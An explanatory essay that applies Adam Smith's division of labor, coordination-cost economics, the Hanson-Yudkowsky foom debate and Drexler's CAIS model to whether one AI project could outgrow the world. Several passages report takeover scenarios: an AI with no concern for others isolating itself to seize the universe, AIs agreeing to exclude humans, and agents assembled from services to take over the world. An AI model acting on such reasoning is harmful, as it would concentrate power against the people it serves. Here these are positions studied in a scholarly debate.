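# The division of labor as an argument against one AI project outgrowing the world

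## Smith's division of labor and the question it is applied to

The division of labor is the splitting of production into tasks done by different specialists, either within one organization or among many that trade with one another. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and the concentration of power, people cite it as an argument against one AI project outgrowing the world. A project here means one organization and its AI systems, acting under a single direction. It outgrows the world if it starts with a small share of the world's capability and comes to have more than everyone else combined.

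The idea of the division of labor comes from Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher who opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with it. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson used it to question whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. He debated the point with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2008 exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

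### Local and shared explosions

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The explosion is local (nicknamed "foom") if the gains stay inside one project, and shared if they spread through the economy so that producers in general speed up together.

Hanson described a local intelligence explosion in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In his description, a single machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, starts out so weak that one person with the usual tools can generally beat it. Within weeks, say, it is strong enough to take over the world. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he allows days to months. Hanson granted that smarter machines might greatly raise overall growth rates and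 that the growth might be uneven, but he found this degree of unevenness implausible. Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that he does expect a local explosion. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about who will hold the improvements.

### The size of the claim

Suppose a project starts at one ten-thousandth the size of the rest of the world. The measure could be output, or capital, or the amount of useful research done in a month; the arithmetic is the same. To draw level, the project must grow 10,000 times over relative to everyone else. Each doubling that the project makes and the rest of the world does not make multiplies the ratio by two, so the number of extra doublings it needs is

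log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3.

Thirteen extra doublings leave the project at about 82% of the size of the rest of the world, and a fourteenth takes it to about 164%. If the project doubles *a* times while the rest doubles *b* times, it draws level when *a* − *b* ≈ 13.3. Growth shared by both doesn't change their relative size. The research organization Forethought makes the same point about nations in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025): if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times the size.

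The world economy takes about fifteen years to double, by Hanson's figure. A project that doubled twice as often would need about two centuries to catch up. To catch up in four weeks, with everyone else practically standing still, it would have to double about every two days. If AI sped up everyone, so that the rest of the world doubled every month, the rest would double twelve times in a year. To catch up in that year, the project would have to double a little more than 25 times, or about once every two weeks. Faster growth everywhere shortens the time needed, but the project must still double about 13 more times than the rest of the world.

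The starting share makes only a modest difference, because starting with half as much capital adds just one doubling to the number needed to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Nine doublings bring the company to $512 trillion. If it has nine months before a rival catches up in AI, its capital has to double every month, assuming the other $400 trillion does not grow in the meantime. Forethought thought such an outcome plausible but unlikely.

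An AI project can outgrow the world only if it keeps improving faster than everyone else through many doublings. Whether it can do that depends on where improvement comes from, which Smith thought was mainly the division of labor.

### Pins and nails

Smith began with pin-making, a trade he called very trifling. The book's first chapter, online as Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, describes about eighteen operations. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth points it, and a fifth grinds the top to receive the head. Making the head takes two or three more operations, and fixing it on, whitening the pins and putting them into paper are separate jobs. Smith had seen a small, badly equipped workshop where ten men, some of them doing two or three operations each, made about twelve pounds of pins a day. At upwards of 4,000 pins to the pound, that is about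 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith estimated that each man, working separately and without training in the trade, would have made fewer than twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one, which makes the gain at least 240-fold.

That ratio somewhat overstates the gain from dividing labor, since Smith's lone worker lacks training as well as colleagues. His figures for nails make a fairer comparison. A blacksmith who has never made nails produces two or three hundred bad ones in a day, one who makes them occasionally produces eight hundred to a thousand, and a boy who has never done any other work produces more than 2,300. The full-time specialist therefore makes two to three times as many as the competent part-timer. Each worker still makes the whole nail, so this difference measures the gain from practice and excludes any further gain from splitting the work into steps.

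Smith attributed the gain to three causes. Workers who do one thing all day become more dexterous at it. They also save the time that others lose in changing tasks. A country weaver who keeps a small farm has to walk from loom to field and back, and Smith thought that even within one workshop a man "saunters a little" before he settles to the next job. Finally, people who give their whole attention to one simple operation are likely to find easier ways of doing it, so specialization leads to the invention of machines. His example was a boy, hired to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, who tied a string to the handle so that the engine would work the valve and he could play. Edwin Cannan, the editor whose notes Econlib reproduces, judged the story largely mythical.

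The third cause, invention, is the most relevant to outgrowing the world because it can keep raising output, whereas dexterity and saved time raise it to a higher level and then add little more. Besides the workmen's own inventions, Smith credited many improvements to specialist machine-makers and some to "philosophers", meaning people whose trade is to observe and to combine ideas from distant fields. The philosophers' work is also divided into branches, each with its own experts, and this increases the quantity of science. On this account, producing new knowledge depends on specialists as much as making pins does.

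### Exchange and the extent of the market

In his second chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith argues that nobody planned the division of labor. A hunter who is good at making bows finds that he gets more venison by trading bows for it than by hunting, so he becomes an armourer. Smith thought the differences in talent that seem to explain why people have different trades are mostly a result of those trades. He says that a philosopher and a street porter were much alike until the age of six or eight. His argument therefore applies even to nearly identical workers, as long as they have some way of bringing their different products together. Smith thought people do this through exchange, whereas dogs cannot trade, so a greyhound gains nothing from a mastiff's strength.

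From this he drew a limit, stated in the title of his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A specialist has to sell nearly everything he makes. A nailer who makes a thousand nails a day, three hundred days a year, produces 300,000 nails, and in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even one day's worth in a year. So there were no nailers there, and every farmer was butcher, baker and brewer to his own family. Cheap transport widens the market. Six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty wagons with a hundred men and four hundred horses. Smith argued that this is why industry begins to subdivide along coasts and navigable rivers long before it does inland.

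If a larger market supports finer specialization, and finer specialization yields more output and invention, then growth depends on the size of the whole trading area, and any group that cuts itself off from trade is at a disadvantage. Forethought reaches a similar result with a model in which bigger economies grow faster. In that model, a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest of the world by isolating itself, because the other three quarters can trade among themselves and grow faster. Autarky, or producing what one needs without trade, lets a country or bloc outgrow the rest only if it already has more than half of world output.

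### The workshop and the coat

Smith's most famous example does not show this dependence on outsiders very well. The ten pin-makers work in one workshop, presumably for one owner who directs them, and do not sell one another wire and pin-heads. The workshop still has to buy metal and find customers for its 48,000 pins a day, but the specialization that produces the large gain in output takes place entirely inside it.

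Smith ended the same chapter with a different kind of example, the coarse woollen coat of a day-laborer. A shepherd, a sorter of wool, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver, a fuller and a dresser all helped make it, along with the merchants and carriers who moved the materials and the sailors and shipbuilders needed to bring dyestuffs from distant parts of the world. Making the shepherd's shears alone required a miner, a charcoal-burner, a bricklayer, a millwright and a smith, among others. Smith concluded that the humblest person in a civilized country depends on the cooperation of many thousands of people. Most of them never meet, and no one directs them as a group.

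Smith used the same phrase for both cases and began with the smaller one, the pin factory, because its division of labor was easy to see. A trade that supplies a minor want employs few people, and an observer can often see all of them at once in one workshop. The great manufactures employ so many people in every branch that no building could hold them all, and a visitor seldom sees more than one branch at a time. The division of labor may go much further there but be harder to notice.

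Smith's two examples have different implications for the question about AI. The pin factory shows that specialists are far more productive together than apart, but one organization could employ all of them. Only the coat example shows producers who cannot do without outsiders. An argument that a single AI project must remain tied to the rest of the world therefore has to rest on the coat example, and it must also explain why the project could not bring so many trades in-house.

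### Where specialization stops

The size of the market, Smith's limit, is not the only check on specialization. If it were, the pin-makers of England should have merged, sold to the whole country, and divided the eighteen operations more finely still. In a 1992 paper, *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (reprinted as a book chapter, Becker and Murphy, 1994), the University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy asked why this had not happened. Their answer was coordination cost, the cost of making specialists' work fit together. People shirk when they receive only a small share of what the group produces, those whose task is indispensable can hold out for a bigger share, and messages get lost. These problems tend to grow with the number of specialists.

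In their model, making a good requires a continuous range of tasks, and output is only as large as the output of the least-supplied task, so none can be skipped. A team of *n* identical workers divides the range equally, each taking 1/*n* of it. Net output per member is

*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *B* is the gross output per member, *H* is the general knowledge available, and *C* is the coordination cost per member. Both *B* and *C* rise with *n*. The best team size is the one at which

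*Bₙ* = *Cₙ*,

where the subscript means the change that comes from a small increase in *n*. In words: specialization should go on until the extra output per member from dividing the work further equals the extra coordination cost per member. Beyond that point a finer division still makes each worker better at the job, but the cost of fitting the jobs together eats up more than the gain.

Smith's limit survives as a special case. If *Bₙ* is greater than *Cₙ* for every team smaller than *N*, the number of workers in the market, then the team takes in everybody and only the size of the market holds it back. If specialization brought no gain at all, the best team would have one member, which is autarky. Between these extremes the answer depends on how steeply the costs climb. With one of the functional forms that the paper uses, *y* = *AHᵞnᶿ* − *λnᵝ*, where *A* stands for the level of technology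 and *λ* scales the coordination cost, the best size is

*n\** = (*θAHᵞ* / *βλ*)^(1/(*β* − *θ*)), with *β* > *θ*.

If *θ* = ½ and *β* = 1½, for example, halving the coordination cost parameter *λ* doubles the best team size and raises net output per member by about 41%. An increase in general knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile, so knowledge and specialization reinforce each other.

Becker and Murphy thought coordination cost was usually the tighter limit on specialization in modern economies. If market size were the limit, they argued, each specialist would be the only one of a kind, as may well happen in a small town. Yet any large city has many psychiatrists, copy editors and translators with nearly the same skills, who could divide their fields further and do not. Becker and Murphy relied on such cases and did not measure coordination costs, and they conceded that a determined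 reader could explain the cases by differences in quality or by separate local markets. The same doubt applies to the pin factories, although separate local markets are a weaker explanation there because pins were cheap to ship.

Becker and Murphy's "team" can lie within one firm or stretch across many. For example, the companies that supply car doors to General Motors belong to the team that makes its cars. The condition *Bₙ* = *Cₙ* therefore determines how finely to divide the work, but not who should own the pieces. Ownership depends on whether it costs less to coordinate specialists through a firm's internal rules or through contracts and prices. Where trade is cheaper, firms buy in more and make less themselves. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Becker and Murphy held that prices coordinate specialists well across an economy because they make use of knowledge that no one person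 has in full.

Large organizations can grow without replacing trade. Davis (2003), in *Toward a Unified Transaction Cost Theory of Economic Organization*, built a model in which firms and markets are complements in exploiting the division of labor, so firms get bigger as trade between them increases. In such a world, a project could become very large and still buy from everyone. To outgrow its suppliers, it would have to repeatedly gain more from the trade than they do, or take over their work and coordinate it at a lower cost than the market does.

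## Hanson's argument from specialization and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson's argument is about the division of labor that Smith illustrated with the woollen coat, in which producers all over the world depend on one another. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson credited the "worldwide division of labor" with making humans rich, and he doubted that people would soon give it up. He did not mention Smith there, or in the 2008 posts that returned to the idea. He complained that futurists kept imagining parts of the economy that hardly needed the rest, such as self-sufficient space colonies or factories that could make anything. He noted that self-sufficient colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, yet almost nobody wants to build them there. He suspected that people make this mistake because human minds evolved in small tribes that produced nearly everything they used.

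Hanson argued that a small group would need a technology with two unusual properties to outgrow the rest of the world. Progress in it must depend only on advances in the same field, which the group can keep producing at will, and success in that field must be enough to take over everything else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. In chip design, for example, the problems keep getting harder, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on them.

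### The argument in five premises

The pieces of the case that Hanson published between 1999 and 2014 fit together as follows:

1. Capability comes mainly from a very large number of small, specific improvements. Single innovations that help with nearly everything are rare.
2. Many specialized producers and users make these improvements, and each builds on what the others have made.
3. A project that trades with the others shares its gains with them, because it pays suppliers, sells products and leaks some of what it learns.
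4. A project that cuts itself off keeps its gains but loses the others' improvements and the income from sales.
5. A small project could therefore outgrow the world only if it were so much better at innovation that it outdid everyone else combined, and nothing known about AI gives one project that advantage over its rivals.

Hanson concludes that a local explosion is unlikely but not impossible. In his 2011 live debate with Yudkowsky, he said he saw a small chance of one and was glad somebody was working on it.

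### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions on improving them in a closed loop, while selling little, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

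The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to such a plan. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could have outgrown the world, it should have been this one. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

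Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that Engelbart would have failed to pull ahead of the world. Suppose a team gets a 50% boost in productivity, which leads to a further 10% and then another 1%. The team is then about 67% more productive, which is not enough to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. Such a team also gets most of its progress from outside, as chips, electricity and published science. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds just 0.5% to the total. He concluded that a project can outgrow the world only if it does most of the work behind its progress itself.

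### Inputs that a project has to buy

An illustration with invented figures shows how much outside inputs can hold a project back. A project spends $100 on the inputs for one unit of output and needs them in fixed proportions. AI then makes $80 worth of these inputs nearly free, while the prices of the rest stay the same. The project still has to spend $20 per unit, so its output per dollar rises at most fivefold. If a share *s* of its costs becomes free, the limit is

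1 / (1 − *s*).

At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and at 100% this limit disappears. To gain a 10,000-fold advantage from cheaper inputs alone, the project would have to eliminate 99.99% of its costs.

The same formula fits some figures in *Dreams of Autarky* about nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods with atomic precision. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and the physical capital used in it at about 5%. If nanotechnology made only that capital free, manufactured output per dollar would rise by half at most. Making the rest cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, which needed far better AI than existed then.

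The formula limits output per dollar, not the project's size. A project five times as productive as its rivals can reinvest its profits and keep growing, and it may find substitutes for whatever stays expensive. But the more it grows, the more it has to buy from suppliers, who can expand only so fast and may raise their prices. Hanson included this effect in a 2008 list of factors that influence how far the best competitor gets ahead, noting that where firms need inputs from each other, the winner's gains also benefit its suppliers.

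Hanson argued that leakage also makes outcomes less lopsided. The more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best, and shared standards make it easier to use what leaks. He thought this was the main reason farming and industry produced much less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others. In 2011 he said that about half of the spread of farming came from the first farmers taking over territory, and half from neighbors who copied them and interbred with them. Yudkowsky objected that an organization can keep secrets if it is willing to accept the drawbacks, as the US National Security Agency does. Hanson replied that firms often choose to let information leak. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that its employees will carry secrets to competitors, but accepts this because it learns its competitors'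 secrets the same way.

### Architecture and content

A project could do without other people's small improvements if it found something powerful enough to replace them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this possibility in terms of architecture and content. Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones, including specific knowledge and skills. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. If architecture matters more, the project that finds the key insights first might get far ahead of the others.

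Hanson tested the second possibility with some arithmetic. Suppose there are twenty deep insights, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and so helps the project just enough to find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Hanson said that a millionfold gain would be nowhere near enough for an AI that starts out weaker than one person. Even an AI that started out equal to one person would have only about 1/5,700 of the capability of six billion people after twenty doublings, which is roughly a millionfold gain. But a project that started with one ten-thousandth of the rest of the world's capability would be about a hundred times as capable as everyone else after the same twenty doublings, if everyone else's capability did not grow. The calculation therefore counts against what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", but much less against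 a large laboratory.

Yudkowsky thought a few insights might be enough, and in 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more major ones to understand intelligence. He also pointed to the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has almost the same parts, yet gave humans an overwhelming advantage. Hanson answered that humans won because language let them accumulate cultural content and because other species could not copy them. He compared a mind to New York City, which is good because of thousands of particular things, and said that a better-planned city in the desert would not attract many New Yorkers. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a single machine with a function.

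Hanson's later statements emphasized scope, meaning the range of tasks that an innovation improves. He argued in 2011 that innovations with wider scope are rarer and usually require more small supporting innovations. An innovation in intelligence as a whole would have to improve nearly every mental task. In 2014, he made a similar case on Overcoming Bias against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A system that innovates well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a project that innovates far better than the world needs much better versions of thousands of them. Better software may help to write still better software, but that gives one project little advantage if everyone else benefits nearly as much. Hanson compared expecting one project to outgrow the world to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging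 it by himself.

Hanson allowed one important exception, the whole-brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular person's brain accurate enough to think as that person does. An emulation is useless until it works, and then it has everything the person knows, so a great deal of content arrives at once. If modeling the brain cells was the last obstacle, and computers were already cheap, the first team to succeed could make many emulations very quickly. He thought this order of events relatively unlikely.

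### Swallowing the supply chain

Yudkowsky replied that an advanced project might no longer need suppliers. In his 2008 post "Total Nano Domination", he began with fully developed nanotechnology. A factory that builds things from atoms can find raw materials in its surroundings, and if it can make solar cells, it can supply its own power. Engelbart would have had to build a chip plant and a power station to be that independent. Yudkowsky guessed that someone in 1950 with a modern computer could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. Someone with a nanofactory and a library of designs might be able to, because the factory can make more factories.

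He conceded that the change might come gradually. Machines might first make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. By then rivals would have similar machines. Even with manufacturing solved, design and debugging would take immense work, and perhaps no single group would be doing more than a fraction of it.

But the researchers might become software too. If emulated researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead gives them nearly a year of thinking time. An improvement that makes them think 50% faster speeds up all their later research, including the search for the next improvement, and the nanofactories can put each new design to use almost immediately. The project has then, in Yudkowsky's word, "swallowed" both its supply chain and its research chain, and a small lead can keep growing. He claimed that races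 become less stable as projects swallow more of these chains, but not that one project would necessarily win. He expected AIs that redesign themselves to improve even faster than emulations.

Hanson and Yudkowsky then disagreed about whether automation leads to self-sufficiency. Hanson thought it need not, since each group might automate a different part of production and ship its output to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that although sending information costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own chips rather than sending them to distant specialized processors. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were each well adapted to current conditions, and asked whether anyone knew in which direction future conditions would change them.

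Hanson's argument shows that machines could do all the world's work without any one project doing all of its own. It does not show that a project determined to be self-sufficient would fail, and *Dreams of Autarky* describes a high degree of self-sufficiency as physically possible but unlikely to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for others would judge this differently. He supposed that it would value sharing technology and trading at 10, and taking over the universe at 1,000, so it could accept a very wasteful period of isolation. Hanson answered that people can turn any big technology into an all-or-nothing contest by expecting others to treat it as one. Anyone who thought AI was naturally more prone to such contests than earlier technologies therefore needed a further argument.

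### Trade between differently built AIs

Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects could trade improvements easily even if they wanted to. In his 2008 post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he observed that nobody writing an AI program bought ready-made knowledge for it. Programmers sometimes started from a shared database of examples, but each program still had to learn from them itself. Suppose that two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Even if they run the same code, he argued, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, and if they have different architectures the barrier is much higher. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs on different code, so improvements would tend to stay where they were made.

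Yudkowsky also argued that there is a division of labor within the mind. The brain has specialized parts that pass information to one another, and each human ability comes from many of them working together. He expected an AI that could match people at biology research, for example, to be able to learn many other jobs, just as he would expect an economy that could manufacture toasters to be able to manufacture other things. On this view, one AI resembles a whole pin factory and has less reason to trade with other minds than a human specialist does.

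Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that most technologies begin in many forms and converge on common standards as people learn what works. Early cars, for example, included steam-powered ones. Those who stay with unusual standards tend to lose out. He argued that AI researchers built incompatible systems because they wanted to publish papers, whereas companies with customers try much harder to match standards and share components. He also called the idea that the right architecture could reach human-level intelligence from raw data alone "pure fantasy". In his view, an AI would have to inherit much of the content people had already accumulated.

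Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a research prototype, built before there was an industry with common standards. He made an exception for AIs designed to share what they learn with others running the same code. A newer version of his reply is based on that exception.

### Copies of one model

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagined a company in which AIs do all the work and management. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Once the company had one excellent AI engineer, it could make a million copies for the cost of the computing power. It could copy whole teams that had worked well together, or replace 30,000 middle managers with copies of the chief executive. Smaller copies could specialize, each with deep knowledge of one job, and a central model could absorb what they learned. The copies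 could communicate through their internal numerical representations, which Patel thought would almost eliminate misunderstanding.

Smith's argument already allowed for specialists who start out identical, so copying would matter more for Becker and Murphy's coordination costs. Patel expected copies with a common purpose to have no reason to shirk or hold out for a larger share, and to rarely lose messages. If he is right, one project could contain a very fine division of labor and need little effort to coordinate it. Combined with Yudkowsky's point about incompatible minds, this would make trade easy within a project and difficult between projects, as a local explosion requires.

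Patel was 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. He expected much larger companies, but not necessarily one that absorbed the whole economy. He borrowed an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen that a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. If a company grows too large, its plans may drift away from what would succeed in the market.

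Copying an AI engineer does not produce the chips and electricity that the copies run on, so the project still has to buy these or learn to make them. AI might also make contracts between companies cheaper to negotiate and check, which would give the project less reason to take over its suppliers' work. Rivals with good models can copy them too. Hanson said in 2011 that the advantages of digital minds, which run on silicon and have code that can be modified, are available to every competing team. Copying therefore helps one project outgrow the others only if it has a better model or can run many more copies.

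### Growth that leaves people behind

Yudkowsky thought people might still lose even if no single project outgrew the world. He imagined many AIs that trade with one another and improve together. People could use few of the AIs' improvements, because nobody can upgrade a biological brain the way an AI can upgrade its code. Humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt any new technology.

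Economists have a standard reason to expect trade to continue even then. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided they differ in how much of one good they give up to produce another. For example, an AI might be able to produce 1,000 designs or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person one design or one repair. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it does and the person gives up one, so both gain if the person does repairs for, say, five designs each.

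Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, accepted the theorem but said it leaves out the time and effort of training workers, supervising them and checking their work. In the illustration, the AI could do the repair itself in 36 seconds, so it has no reason to hire the person if explaining the job and checking the result would take longer than that. Yudkowsky expected minds that think at computer speed to find almost any dealings with people too slow and unreliable to be worthwhile. Even if some trade continues, the theorem does not guarantee that a person can live on what they earn from it.

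Hanson's answer relied more on institutions than on human labor. He argued that AIs with conflicting interests would need property rights and law to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could not easily get rid of humans without threatening those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that AIs could trivially agree to exclude humans from the system, partly because they could inspect one another's code. Hanson considered this "far from easy". He expected future societies to enforce limited rights to property such as land or sunlight, and thought that even a tiny fraction of a vastly larger income would be plenty for people who no longer produced anything.

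But Hanson did not think every old claim would survive. He wrote that a legal system that gave most of the world's income to a few unproductive "ancients" would not be enforced. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system. This is a difficulty for Hanson, because AIs that can agree to cancel large human claims might also be able to cancel small ones. His answer works only if the AIs would lose less by honoring small claims than they would risk by breaking the rules they depend on.

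## AI as many specialized services: Drexler and economies of agents

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an advanced AI project would trade with others or do everything itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the assumption in many such scenarios that the most capable AI will be a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world and rewrites itself. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general capability belongs to a large collection of task-focused services, some of which develop new services.

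### Services that develop services

A service is a limited task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. To translate superbly, it might need to know much about history, chemistry and psychology, but the task does not reward plans that reach beyond the text. Large services use smaller ones, as when a self-driving car relies on separate services for perception, planning and guidance.

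Drexler separated doing a task from learning to do it. People do both at once, but a developer can train an AI system, freeze it and release it as a fixed product. His example was Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. The company pools the cars' experience, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to all of them. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/*N*.

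Improvement therefore doesn't require a system that modifies itself. AI research consists of many tasks, such as devising training methods, searching for better network designs, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too. A service that finds better network designs helps developers build better systems, some of which then do research tasks and speed up the next round of improvements. Drexler thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he saw no obvious limit to its pace.

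The collection of services is "comprehensive" because it can expand to tasks that no existing service covers. For such a task, a client can turn to a service that develops new services, perhaps by training a new system or combining existing ones. Drexler argued that the collection could then do anything people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people can.

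### Modules and pins

Drexler mentioned Adam Smith's pin-making example only briefly, in the thirty-eighth of the report's forty sections. Specialization supports his case, but the case rests much more on software engineering. Programmers divide a large system into modules and specify what each must do, so that other modules can use it without depending on how it works inside. Drexler called modularity and abstraction perhaps the most fundamental principles of the field and expected them to hold for superintelligent systems too. Throughout the report he returned to the practical benefits of letting developers test modules separately, reuse them, and control what information each one receives.

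Drexler's reasons for specialization also differ from Smith's. Smith's workers gained from practice and from not switching tasks, and a computer may need neither. Drexler argued that knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so learning them together or merging the daily work would bring little benefit. A single AI that did both would have to reproduce the division internally.

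As evidence, he described a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts had the same design, but during training they specialized in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This fits Smith's view that specialists can start out nearly identical. But one developer can own the whole system, so the experts resemble the workers in Smith's pin factory more than the separate trades that contribute to his woollen coat.

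### Dangerous agents and dominant companies

Drexler accepted that dangerous agents could still be built under CAIS. Services that can build any useful AI can also build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and he thought somebody probably would build one unless others prevented it. He expected such an agent to add little practical value in a world that already had comprehensive services, and he hoped AI security services would be in place by then to contain it.

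The researcher Wei Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare. Commenting on Rohin Shah's summary of the report (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Dai asked why somebody would not connect a few services into an agent as soon as they existed. If doing so quickly might let that person take over the world, they would have a strong motive to try. Drexler would have to reply that the last step from services to agents is hard, but he says little in his report about why.

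CAIS also leaves room for one project to outgrow the world. Drexler expected any single AI system to be weaker than all the others around it combined, because developers can run the same software many times and train it for many purposes. But one project can own many systems. He acknowledged that if progress sped up steeply and depended on proprietary research tools, wide gaps could open between competing groups, leaving one with the strongest capabilities. That group might own services for designing chips, writing software and running experiments without having a unified self-improving agent.

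Pooled learning may even help the largest company. Suppose a dangerous traffic situation comes up once in a million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would encounter it about every ten days, while a rival's fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter it about once in nearly three years.

### Small innovations and separable tasks

Hanson welcomed the report in a review, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), but pointed out that Drexler's argument differed from his own. Hanson's argument is about innovation lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps, while Drexler's is about task lumpiness, the extent to which work requires one large system rather than several separate ones.

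Hanson's claim that innovations are small and Drexler's claim that tasks can be split among specialized services can each be true without the other. If innovations are small but tasks are hard to split, many companies may end up with similar, very broad systems. Even if tasks are easy to split, one company could make an enormous discovery and outgrow the world by selling thousands of narrow services. Whether one project can get far ahead therefore depends more directly on Hanson's claim, because Drexler's mainly concerns how much power any single system would have.

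Task lumpiness still affects company size through what economists call the make-or-buy decision. According to Hanson's summary of the usual findings, a firm does better to make something itself if the thing must fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

Suppose a company can design a part for $11 or buy the design for $10, but finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the work costs another $2. It will design the part itself. If AI reduces those extra costs to 50 cents, buying becomes cheaper. If AI also reduces the cost of in-house design to $9, the company will go back to designing it in-house. AI can therefore lead companies either to buy more from other firms or to do more themselves.

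Hanson compared fears of one giant AI to the prediction by Marx and Engels that monopolists would take over each industry and then merge until a few firms ran everything. He wrote that most scholars no longer expect this of unregulated markets, and he accused AI researchers of ignoring the lesson. He also listed factors that make technology firms large and that governments could change, including patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. The historical record is weaker evidence if AI greatly reduces the cost of managing a big organization, since that cost helped keep past firms small.

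### One model for many tasks

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote the summary, expected task lumpiness to increase. He observed that end-to-end training, in which a single network learns the whole path from raw input to final result without hand-designed modules, had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic, whom Hanson quoted, added that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient.

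In his report, Drexler argues that end-to-end training works when there is one task and a way to score the result. A general system must do many tasks with different inputs and different standards of success, and it is hard to see what single exercise would teach it both witty conversation and skillful driving. Drexler thought it more promising to train separate abilities well and combine them.

Two years later, Shah restated the objection, arguing that at any given time people combine AI systems to do the hardest tasks that AI can do. As data and computing power grow, single systems take over those tasks, and people assemble new combinations for harder ones. Division of labor would continue, at least until AI reached roughly human level, but the particular divisions would keep disappearing.

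Large language models soon made Shah's side of the argument look stronger. A developer trains one model on a huge and varied body of text, and others can then adapt it cheaply to particular jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) explains the economics with invented figures. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, companies will work through the tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion in total instead of $100 trillion. Nearly every task becomes affordable to automate at almost the same time, which is the kind of lump that Hanson thought unlikely. The large initial cost also means only a few companies can supply the best general models.

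The same essay acknowledges that specialization would survive in a different form. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that needs only translation has good reason to use a smaller model adapted to that task.

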